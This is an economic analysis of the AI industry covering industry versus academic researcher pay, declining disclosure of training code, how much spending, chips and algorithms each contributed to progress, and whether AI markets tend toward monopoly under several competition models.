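Between 2001 and 2021, pay for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars. For the top 1% in universities, it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two groups grew by about 400%, compared with 75% for scientists in all fields. The industry figures are probably too low because they leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains.

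Top industry pay was about five times top university pay, but the average man in industry earned only 1.7 times as much as the average man in a university. Between 2011 and 2021, men in the sample averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The university averages include doctoral students and part-time teachers, so the gap between people in comparable jobs may be smaller.

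To find out how moving to industry changes a researcher's work, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry with people who moved between universities. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, which makes the comparison fairer than one with researchers who did not move. The two groups also worked in the same fields, were the same age and moved in the same year. The study covers moves made between 2004 and 2018, from three years before each move to three years after.

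Three years after moving to industry, researchers who had left universities for good were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower. They obtained about 530% more patents a year, but few had patented much before, and their chance of having any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. The two groups had been on similar paths before the move, so the change is probably related to the new job. But people choose when to leave, and some may have moved because they had already lost interest in writing papers.

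The sector totals show the same pattern. While industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points, its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. These shares imply that the average industry researcher went from writing about 40% as many papers as the average academic to about 22% as many. Industry's share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

AI researchers who left for industry earned 63% more than those who changed universities. Among scientists in all fields, the difference was 23%. Aghion and colleagues cite research on new biology PhDs with several job offers, who accepted roughly 20–30% less pay for jobs that gave them freedom or encouraged them to publish. The 23% premium is therefore about what one would expect if companies were paying scientists for the freedom they give up. The premium for AI researchers is far higher, so something else must be raising it.

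AI researchers may not even have more freedom at universities than at companies. According to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), academics with access to computing power typically have between one and eight GPUs, while company researchers may have thousands. Someone who wants to train large AI models therefore has less freedom at a university and, under the model, should accept lower pay to work for a company. Companies instead pay such people more, probably because they are bidding against one another for scarce talent.

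The timing supports this explanation. From the early 2010s, the share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%, and about 70% of those who moved were still there five years later. After the Transformer was introduced in 2017, researchers under 40 moved more often to large firms at least 20 years old, while their moves to other firms stayed flat. These large, older firms already had the data and computing clusters that the Transformer could use.

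The employment data end before ChatGPT's release, and competition for researchers has since become fiercer. Some academics used to split their time between a university and a company, which let them keep teaching. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), a New York University professor argued that these joint appointments had declined because companies were offering millions of dollars for full-time work. Other professors had noticed no change.

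### How much companies disclose

Researchers who build products may publish less because they have less time to write papers, so publishing less is not necessarily a sign of secrecy. Model releases are more direct evidence. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models from 2025. Of these, 80 came without their training code, four had open-source code, and the other 11 had code that was restricted or of unknown status. Companies made 87 of the 95, so at least 72 company models came without their training code.

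Training code is the software that turns data into a finished model. Without it, outside researchers have trouble reproducing a result or finding out which part of a method was responsible for it. In 2020 developers released about as many notable models with open-source training code as without any, but by 2023 most came without it. This was partly because universities, which have more reason to publish, were building fewer of the notable models. Universities built only one in 2025, which is too few for a useful direct comparison between the sectors.

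The Transformer is the obvious counterexample, since Google published it and competitors have built on it ever since. A firm that cared only about capturing the profits from its research would presumably have kept it secret.

Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, treat such decisions as a bargain between scientists and their employer. Many scientists have a "taste for science" and want to publish, while their employer would often prefer them not to, so permission to publish becomes part of a scientist's compensation. The company gives up little by granting it when a result is years from a product, as the Transformer probably seemed to be in 2017. As the commercial stakes grow, the company gives up more by allowing publication and may prefer to offer cash. The rise in pay and the decline in disclosure are both consistent with this account,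 though neither proves it.

Open-weight models are a second, partial counterexample. Those without restrictions on use were the second most common kind of notable release in 2025, after models available through an API, a connection that lets other software use a model on its developer's computers. Most developers that publish a model's parameters keep its training code and data to themselves, so other people can use the model but aren't shown how to make it. A company that gives models away for commercial reasons, as Meta did with Llama, can also stop when those reasons change, whereas a university scientist who stops publishing gives up the main reward of the job.

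### Whether research topics have narrowed

If companies neglect work that is far from a product, the range of AI research should shrink as they hire a larger share of researchers. The evidence for this is thin. Akcigit and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Roman Jurowetzki and others, which found that scholars who moved to industry produced less novel work. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, 2022) found that academic AI research covers a wider range of topics than company research. Neither finding proves that the field as a whole has narrowed. University researchers still write most of the papers, and the field has grown so much that a neglected topic may have more people working on it than before.

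Some narrowing of research would be healthy in any case. Arrow argued that when little is known, research should follow many different lines at once, and that researchers should drop the weaker ones as evidence builds up. Deep learning beat older methods on many tasks, so researchers would probably have concentrated on it whoever employed them. The case against company research is stronger if researchers abandoned promising lines because no firm could profit from them, but that is much harder to measure than a decline in variety. Arrow also thought that choosing well among lines of research requires information to flow freely between projects. If companies conceal their failed experiments, other researchers may keep working on ideas those companies have already ruled out.

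Universities also face pressures that narrow research. A record benchmark score is easy to explain and easy for reviewers to compare, and it establishes who got there first. The priority rule therefore gives academics a good reason to chase benchmarks, even though companies with more compute now hold most of the top scores. Aghion and colleagues also worry that citations are a noisy measure of a paper's value and that rewarding them might encourage fads.

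Universities have also become more commercial. The US Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 let them patent discoveries made with government money, and patents granted to university scientists rose from 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998. This weakens the contrast between universities and companies less in AI than in biotechnology, because only about 5% of AI patents in Akcigit and colleagues' data came from universities by the end of the period. Outside jobs may matter more. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and these figures leave out most consulting. A professor who works part of the week at a company has to choose between the university's rewards and the company's each time a result is ready to publish.

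## How much of AI's acceleration the market explains

People who credit the market with AI's rapid progress usually rely on an argument with four steps:

1. AI progress has depended heavily on compute.
2. Compute grew quickly mainly because developers spent more on it, not because chips got cheaper.
3. Only companies that expected revenue would have spent that much.
4. Market incentives therefore sped up the field.

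The evidence on compute and spending is good. The claim that nobody else would have paid is much harder to support, and the size of the market's effect depends on whether it is true.

### How much progress depended on compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes "The Bitter Lesson", an influential 2019 essay by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that breakthroughs since the 1950s had come more often from simple methods that could use extra computing power than from researchers' attempts to build their own knowledge into programs.

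In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute and how much from better techniques. Compute accounted for 77% of the score of the best model in the first year of the data, and 88% for the best model in the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5.

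Compute mattered less away from the frontier, so it explains less of the progress in cheap, useful models than in record scores. Across all 809 models, it explained only about a third of the differences in scores, and the major developers cut the compute needed to reach one modest score by a factor of fifty.

The data also mostly miss reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the top score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The change of method clearly helped, but developers still need a lot of compute because reasoning models use so much of it to answer each question, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out.

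### More money or cheaper chips

Growth in training compute equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in the compute a dollar buys. Korinek and Vipra give long-run growth rates of 4.1 times a year for compute and 3.09 times for its cost, which implies that compute per dollar grows about 1.33 times a year. Epoch AI's rates from November 2026 are higher. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and training costs about 3.5 times, which implies growth of about 1.43 times a year in compute per dollar.

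| Growth over five years | Long-run rates | Recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,160 times | 3,100 times |
| Spending on training | 280 times | 530 times |
| Compute per dollar | 4.1 times | 6 times |

Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are most fairly measured with logarithms, which count a hundredfold increase twice as much as a tenfold one. By this measure, spending accounts for about 80% of the growth in compute at the long-run rates and 78% at the recent ones. If budgets had stayed flat, cheaper chips alone would have taken more than twenty years to produce either of these five-year increases.

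Chip sales data lead to a similar estimate. Epoch AI collected sales, prices and specifications for 24 AI chips. By its figures, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on them in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending grew about sixteenfold, while performance per dollar grew only about 2.5-fold. Spending therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in total computing performance sold. The performance figures come from specification sheets, and chips can perform well below them in real workloads.

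The effects of higher spending and better chips can't be separated as cleanly as in the arithmetic. Nvidia and its competitors design their newest chips for AI buyers, so AI spending probably caused some of the improvement in performance per dollar. Strong demand also lets Nvidia charge high margins, so some of the spending went to Nvidia's profit instead of more compute.

Some of the extra money also went on longer training runs rather than bigger clusters. Run length has grown by about 1.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The cost of a single run may also be growing more slowly than it did. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which works out at about a doubling each year. Total compute budgets are rising faster. Epoch AI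 estimates that OpenAI's triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples.

### Better algorithms

Developers have also learned to get more out of the same compute. Researchers measure this as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and their estimates differ widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold fall each year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives a high estimate, but it covers only the easier task of matching a level that another model has already reached.

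Controlled experiments give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result twelvefold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. Together, the improvements raised compute efficiency about 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han expected a low figure because some designs are worth using only in models far larger than theirs.

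In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that idea by removing modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for 2012–2023. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older network design that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

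Extending these curves to 2023 compute budgets gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The extrapolation is bold, because the largest experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a leading 2023 model. But if it is roughly right, a decade of better algorithms helped developers with small compute budgets far less than those with large ones.

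The share of AI's acceleration that spending explains depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table combines the recent rates for spending and chips with four such estimates.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Spending | Cheaper chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han) | 61% | 17% | 22% |
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 53% | 15% | 32% |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 46% | 13% | 41% |
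| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 32% | 9% | 59% |

On these figures, spending explains between a third and three-fifths of progress, much less than its share of the growth in compute. But if algorithms deliver their full benefit only at scale, some of the progress in the last column is also due to spending.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, though perhaps not much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which is within reach of many university groups. But a survey described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. These findings can both be true if confirming a large improvement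 takes much more compute than finding a small one.

### Who else could have paid

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). That is about four times the $181.4 billion that the US government proposed to spend on all research and development in fiscal 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, 2025). Federal agencies requested $3.1 billion for AI research in fiscal 2024 (Petersen, *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities*, 2026).

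These totals measure different things. The companies' figure includes spending on data centres that serve customers and on Amazon's warehouses. The government's regular accounts of AI research, which the federal computing programme NITRD helps to compile, track nondefence work, so they may leave out military projects. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute is a closer comparison. At roughly $5 billion in 2024, it exceeded the federal request for AI research.

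Public funding has started to grow. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that US agencies committed over $5 billion in July 2026 to the Genesis Mission, which will apply AI to 278 scientific projects. The four companies spend that much in just over two days at their third-quarter pace.

Government spending on AI is a poor guide to what governments would have spent without the companies, because a government has little reason to build a frontier model when several firms are already racing to build one at their own expense. States have paid for enormous technical projects with no prospect of revenue. The Apollo programme cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, roughly $300 billion in today's money. At its peak, NASA took more than 4% of the federal budget, and the same share today would be around $300 billion a year. More recently, governments have set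 aside large sums for computer chips on strategic grounds. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in the European Union and a single Chinese state fund of $47.5 billion.

Apollo shows that a state can spend on this scale, but it had a clear goal and a Cold War rival. Before ChatGPT, the case for a government to put billions into language models would have rested on scaling curves and some impressive demonstrations. Investors had little more evidence than that, but they still put money in. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye.

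The earliest spending did not depend on revenue. OpenAI was still a non-profit without a product in 2017, when it spent $30 million on computing. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave that figure in court in 2026 and said that the company expected to spend $50 billion that year, according to the news digest *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*. Donors could cover $30 million, but nobody donates $50 billion, and revenue now clearly drives the spending. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to about $105 billion in August 2026. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the additional compute needed to improve the models again.

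Therefore, only companies paid on this scale. It is plausible that no one else would have done so in the years just before ChatGPT, when the case for spending was weakest, but this is doubtful for the years after it.

### What universities and the games industry supplied

Money on this scale would have achieved little without earlier ideas, most of which came from universities. Klyman and colleagues write that academics invented nearly all of AI's core technologies. They were arguing for more public funding of academic AI, so they had an interest in saying this, but the historical record largely supports their claim.

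A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, of the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon University, made backpropagation widely known as a method for calculating how to adjust each parameter in a network. Fei-Fei Li, one of Klyman's co-authors, led the creation of ImageNet at Princeton and Stanford. Attention, which lets a language model weigh the relevance of each word to the others, came largely from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal in 2014. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley introduced diffusion models, the basis of most image generators, in 2015.

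The main exception is Google's Transformer, though even that did not need a company's budget. Klyman and colleagues estimate that the first one cost less than $1,000 to build. Google's advantage in 2017 was a concentration of talented people working on translation, a problem it had commercial reasons to solve.

The chips came from the video game market. AlexNet was trained on two Nvidia graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. Gamers had by then paid for years of chip development that AI researchers could use almost for free. This supports the claim that markets sped up AI, but not the narrower claim that competition between AI companies did.

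Commercial money probably did more than anything else to shorten the time between an idea and its large-scale use. Backpropagation took about 26 years to get from the 1986 paper to AlexNet, because there wasn't enough data and computing power before then. Attention took eight years to get from a university paper to ChatGPT. Chips were far better by that time, so money does not explain all of the difference.

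### AI without a commercial race

The timing of the growth is evidence against the simplest version of the market argument. Training compute was already doubling about every six months while universities still led, and the rate did not jump when companies took over. Companies more likely continued an existing trend once it had become too expensive for universities. But spending did surge after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since.

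The rates in the tables allow a rough estimate of how much growing training budgets sped up progress. If budgets had stayed flat while chips and algorithms improved as they did, five years of progress would have taken between seven years (if algorithms improve tenfold a year) and thirteen years (if they improve 1.57-fold a year).

Assuming flat budgets is too pessimistic. If public funders and donors had doubled their budgets every year, the same five years of progress would have taken six or seven, and the commercial race would have brought it forward by only a year or two. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and five doublings would bring that to about $150 million for a single training run. Experiments and failed attempts might bring the total to $1.5 billion, if they cost as much relative to the training run as OpenAI's did in 2024. Several governments could have afforded that.

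Both calculations treat the rates as independent, which they are not. Smaller budgets would have reduced demand for AI chips, the number of large experiments and the benefit from algorithms that need scale, so the true delay could be longer. It could also be shorter, because ideas might have spread faster without the companies, which now withhold much of what they learn and have hired many of the academics who would have published it.

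No statistical method can settle how much of AI's acceleration the market explains, because there is no comparable world without the race to study. Researchers can tell from the data where the extra compute came from, but not whether a parliament would have believed the scaling laws in 2020.

How much of the acceleration the market explains also depends on the period. Until about 2020, a determined public funder could have matched the largest AI projects out of an ordinary science budget. But OpenAI's expected compute spending for 2026 is about twice Apollo's average annual cost in today's money.

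## What "winner takes all" means and whether AI fits it

Spending on this scale would be easier to explain if investors expected one firm to end up with nearly all the profit from AI. People who expect this call AI a winner-takes-all market, but they use the phrase for several different ideas, only some of which fit AI. High fixed costs are a good reason to expect only a few large firms at the frontier, but a much weaker reason to expect just one.

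### Reward by rank

In a winner-takes-all market, a small difference in performance often produces a very large difference in reward. The economists Frank and Cook popularized the term in a 1995 book. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Winner-Take-All Society*, they identified two main characteristics of such markets: rewards depend on relative performance, and a few top performers collect most of them. In many jobs, by contrast, pay is roughly proportional to output. Frank and Cook's *Winner-Take-All Society* gives the example of factory workers paid by the piece, where someone who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1% more than someone who assembles 100.

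The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how such markets can arise. Customers have to regard lesser performers as poor substitutes for the best one, and the best performer has to be able to serve a very large audience at little extra cost, as recording allowed musicians to do. The closest example to AI in Frank and Cook's article is personal computer software, which let a handful of developers replace thousands of tax accountants.

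AI meets the cost condition only in part. A developer can copy a model for almost nothing but needs scarce chips to run each copy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, in July 2026, because demand exceeded its capacity. A company that can't serve all its customers can't take the whole market, however good its model is.

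Researchers can measure whether customers see weaker models as poor substitutes. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) analysed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to most companies' models, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They estimate that a capability lead of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the models on sale differ) multiplies a model's share of use about fifteenfold if price and other features are equal. By the same formula, a lead a tenth as large multiplies the share by only about 1.3. Demand is very sensitive to quality, but in a pure winner-takes-all market even the smaller lead would give a model nearly all of the use. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a single line of code, so customers elsewhere probably respond less sharply to differences in quality.

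Many customers do not need the best model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that programmers rely on models near the frontier, while people who use AI for translation or role-play mostly choose much less capable ones. A company therefore gains little from having the top-ranked model for those uses.

### Terms that people confuse with it

Several other terms often appear in the same arguments.

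| Term | Meaning | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | A small advantage brings all or nearly all of the reward | Star musicians |
| Winner takes most | The leader gets most of the reward, but other firms survive | Web search |
| Natural monopoly | One firm can supply the market more cheaply than two or more could | Water pipes |
| Network effect | A product becomes more useful to each user as others join | Telephones |
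| Tipping | Once a firm is far enough ahead, customers keep moving to it until its rivals give up | Video-cassette formats |

A natural monopoly depends on costs, and the firm that holds one need not be better than other firms. A water company keeps its customers because nobody would pay to lay a second set of pipes. Network effects do not always tip a market to one firm. Telephone companies connect calls to one another's customers, so people who choose a small company can still reach everyone.

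Suppose that building an AI model costs F and serving each of q customers costs c. One firm can supply the market for F + cq, while two firms that each build an equivalent model would spend 2F + cq in total. AI is a natural monopoly in the sense that one firm can supply the market for less than two, but so is almost any business with a fixed cost. The comparison also assumes that both firms sell the same thing. If some customers prefer the second firm's model, spending F a second time has produced something of value.

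*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects the view that AI is a natural monopoly and describes three arguments its supporters make. The first is that AI resembles the railways because training is expensive and answering a question is cheap. The second is that more users supply more training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. The third is that the industry is already too concentrated. Only the first argument concerns natural monopoly in the strict sense. The second describes a possible cause of tipping, and a market can have few firms for other reasons.

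### Competition for a market and competition within it

Firms can compete within a market, where they divide the customers and keep trying to win more of them, or they can compete for the market itself, trying to become its only supplier or one of very few. Those competing for the market accept losses now because they expect large profits later.

Korinek and Vipra describe how this happened with digital platforms in the early 2000s. A first firm opened the market, many others followed, and they competed fiercely, often for years and at a loss. Eventually most of them could not sustain the losses and dropped out. The one or few that survived could then charge monopoly prices, and the hope of doing so had attracted the many entrants. Korinek and Vipra think foundation models could plausibly follow the same course, but they do not predict it.

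AI developers' losses do not show what kind of competition they are in. A developer may lose money because it hopes to outlast its rivals, because similar models keep its prices down, or because it is paying for a large new model with revenue from a smaller old one. OpenAI's reported spending is consistent with all three.

A firm with enough money could enter the AI market, but this is not decisive either, because the platform markets also attracted many entrants before they tipped. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outranked the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026.

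### The forces that tipped earlier markets

Korinek and Vipra name four forces that make platform markets tip: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and user inertia. They say markets could also become concentrated through AI that speeds up AI research, and through mergers between developers and their suppliers or distributors.

Economies of scale are the strongest of the four in AI. As frontier models become more expensive to build, a market of a given size can support fewer firms that build them. Korinek and Vipra suspect that this realization motivated several deals in 2024, when large technology companies in effect absorbed the developers Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection's staff and paid $650 million for a licence. A growing market can support more firms, but in 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether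 costs or expected profits would rise faster.

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. AI has them, because one model can serve many markets. Even so, Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in all uses, and that models with similar test scores were often the top choice for different uses.

Network effects are much weaker in AI than on social media. People join a social network because their friends are there, whereas a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when someone else signs up. Users could benefit indirectly if outside developers built products that worked only with one company's model, since more users would attract more developers, whose products would attract more users. OpenAI took a step in this direction in November 2023 by letting people build customized versions of ChatGPT, and people built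 more than a hundred thousand. So far, however, most business customers buy access to a model and build their own software around it, and the value of that software doesn't depend on how many other firms use the same model.

Data feedback is harder to judge. Users' questions, corrections and ratings can help a developer improve its next model, so a popular model might keep improving faster than its rivals. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but write that such data is not the main source of improvement. They also report a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

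For example, suppose a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of conversations its developer has collected. The leader has 100 million conversations and an error rate of 10%, and the follower has 10 million and an error rate of 31.6%. In the next period both increase their data by a fifth, so the leader collects ten times as many new conversations as the follower. The leader's error rate falls by 0.9 percentage points and the follower's by 2.8, so the gap narrows. If every new conversation reduced the error rate by the same amount, the gap would widen instead.

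A follower may also be able to buy data. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that lasting market power will depend heavily on whether firms can trade data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, argues that developers can already get the training data they need from open sources or commercial sellers. This argument is more convincing for general text than for records of how people use a particular product. Taboga points out that a company collects such records only by serving customers, and that competitors cannot buy or easily reproduce them. Data feedback therefore gives popular models some advantage, but there is little evidence that it grows over time.

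User inertia is the tendency to stay with a familiar product even when a better or cheaper one is available. Taboga lists several reasons for it in AI. A chatbot's record of past conversations does not move easily to a competitor. Businesses connect models to their own software, set permissions, and write instructions and tests to suit one model's behavior. Korinek and Vipra add that a flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second service.

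The evidence on businesses is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model. Their occasional use of others looks more like experimentation than a regular division of work among models. Some firms do switch when the savings are large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

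Inertia also differs from the other forces in that it helps smaller firms keep their existing customers, as well as making a dominant firm harder to displace. In a market that already has several established suppliers, it is as likely to keep them all in business as to help one win.

### How many firms a market can hold

A standard economic model shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose customers spend a total of S on AI whatever the price, and n equal firms share the market. Under Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to supply, and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. This is a reasonable starting point for AI because developers have to arrange data-centre capacity well before they sell it.

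Each firm's revenue is S/n. In this model, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers is 1/n, because more firms means more supply and a lower price. Multiplying the two gives each firm's earnings before its fixed cost:

earnings per firm = S/n²

A firm survives only if this is at least as large as its fixed cost F, so the largest number of firms the market can hold is about

n = √(S/F)

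rounded down to a whole number.

| Total revenue (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | √(S/F) | Firms that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 5 | 5 |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 10 | 10 |
| $400 billion | $16 billion | 5 | 5 |
| $400 billion | $64 billion | 2.5 | 2 |

Suppose a market has $100 billion of revenue and each firm has a fixed cost of $4 billion. Five firms would each take in $20 billion, keep a fifth of that after serving their customers, and just cover their fixed costs. If revenue quadruples, the market can hold ten firms if the fixed cost stays the same, but still only five if the fixed cost also quadruples. If the fixed cost instead grows sixteenfold, to $64 billion, two firms each earn $100 billion before paying it. They make large profits, but no third firm enters because each of the three would then earn only $44 billion, not enough to cover the fixed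 cost.

The values in the first row are close to the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 and Anthropic's spending on R&D compute in 2025. But fixed costs have risen since then. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on compute for purposes other than serving customers. With F at $12 billion and S at $100 billion, the formula gives 2.9, so there is room for two firms but not quite three.

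More developers than that are working at or near the frontier. The formula assumes that firms are equal, sell the same product and have to cover their costs. But developers spend very different amounts, investors cover some developers' losses, and large technology companies can fund AI from their other businesses. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of firms changes than for predicting what it will be.

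Recent growth rates are less alarming than Korinek and Vipra feared. Between the start of 2024 and August 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by a factor of roughly 4.5 a year, faster than either training costs or the two companies' total compute budgets, so the room for competitors has probably not shrunk. But revenue started from a very low base, and the room for competitors would shrink if revenue grew more slowly than costs for a few years.

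### When firms compete on quality

These calculations take the fixed cost as given, but Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) considers what happens when firms choose it. An improvement that persuades each customer to pay $10 more is worth $10 million to a firm with a million customers and $1 billion to a firm with a hundred million. As a market grows, each firm therefore has more reason to spend on quality, and its competitors have to spend more as well or lose customers.

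Sutton called these outlays endogenous sunk costs. They are endogenous because firms choose how much to spend, and sunk because a firm cannot recover the money if it leaves the market. A manufacturer that closes can sell its machines, but an AI company would find few buyers for a language model that nobody wants to use. If these costs rise as the market grows, more firms will not necessarily enter.

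*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) works through a numerical version of Sutton's model. Below a critical market size, firms spend only the minimum needed to enter, and the number of firms grows with the square root of market size. Above it, firms also spend on quality, and their number slowly falls as the market grows. The table shows the model's solutions for a market at the critical size and for one a hundred times larger.

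| | Critical size | 100 times larger, fixed cost unchanged | 100 times larger, firms compete on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 3.2 | 32 | 2.6 |
| Fixed cost per firm (critical size = 1) | 1 | 1 | 146 |
| Quality (critical size = 1) | 1 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Price (cost of serving a customer = 1) | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1.62 |

The model allows fractions of a firm, so the last column means two or three firms. If firms did not compete on quality, the larger market would have room for 32 of them, and prices would be close to the cost of serving customers. Competition on quality instead pushes almost all the growth into fixed cost, which rises nearly 150-fold. Customers still benefit because quality rises about tenfold and the price by only 11%, so this kind of concentration does not prove that customers are worse off. Ford and Stern chose the parameters for illustration, so the pattern matters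 more than the exact figures.

Supermarkets are one of the best-studied cases. Paul Ellickson examined 51 local markets and found that four to six firms took most of the sales in each, regardless of the market's size. These firms competed by investing in distribution systems that let every store carry a wider variety of products. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* found a similar pattern in Chile, where concentration fell with market size in retail trades where such spending was unlikely to matter much, but not among supermarkets. Neither study found that one firm took everything, and Sutton's theory does not predict that one will. It sets only a lower limit on concentration.

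AI seems to fit the theory's main assumption that firms compete more by improving quality than by cutting prices. In Zhang and colleagues' data, list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a paid model was on sale. But the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70% a year, because developers kept releasing more capable models at the same price. A developer with an old model usually lost customers without ever changing its price.

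Sutton's argument also requires that quality come mainly from fixed spending. If a better product costs much more to supply to each customer, a large firm has less of an advantage, because it pays that extra cost for every customer too. Pre-training fits this requirement well, but reasoning models fit it less well because part of their quality comes from using more compute on each answer. The more AI progress depends on compute used per answer, the less the market will tend towards a handful of firms.

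The theory allows for many small developers that do not try to match the leaders. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies and groups offering models nearly doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, but most newcomers specialized in open-weight models. The number of developers that keep their models closed stayed fairly stable. A market can therefore gain many suppliers while the number at the frontier hardly changes.

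### Identical models and different ones

Competition works very differently if firms sell identical products and compete only on price, which economists call Bertrand competition. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to build and $2 per million tokens to run, and its only supplier charges $10 per million tokens. If a second firm builds an identical model, each firm can win every customer by undercutting the other, so they cut prices until both charge $2 and neither can recover its $4 billion. A firm that foresees this price war will not enter, so the first supplier can remain the only one and keep charging $10.

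If both firms have already built their models, neither gains by leaving, because the $4 billion is already spent and a price of $2 still covers the cost of running the model. The problem returns when each firm has to decide whether to pay for its next model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI developers have reached this point, because open-weight models push prices down towards running costs while infrastructure, staff and compute remain enormously expensive.

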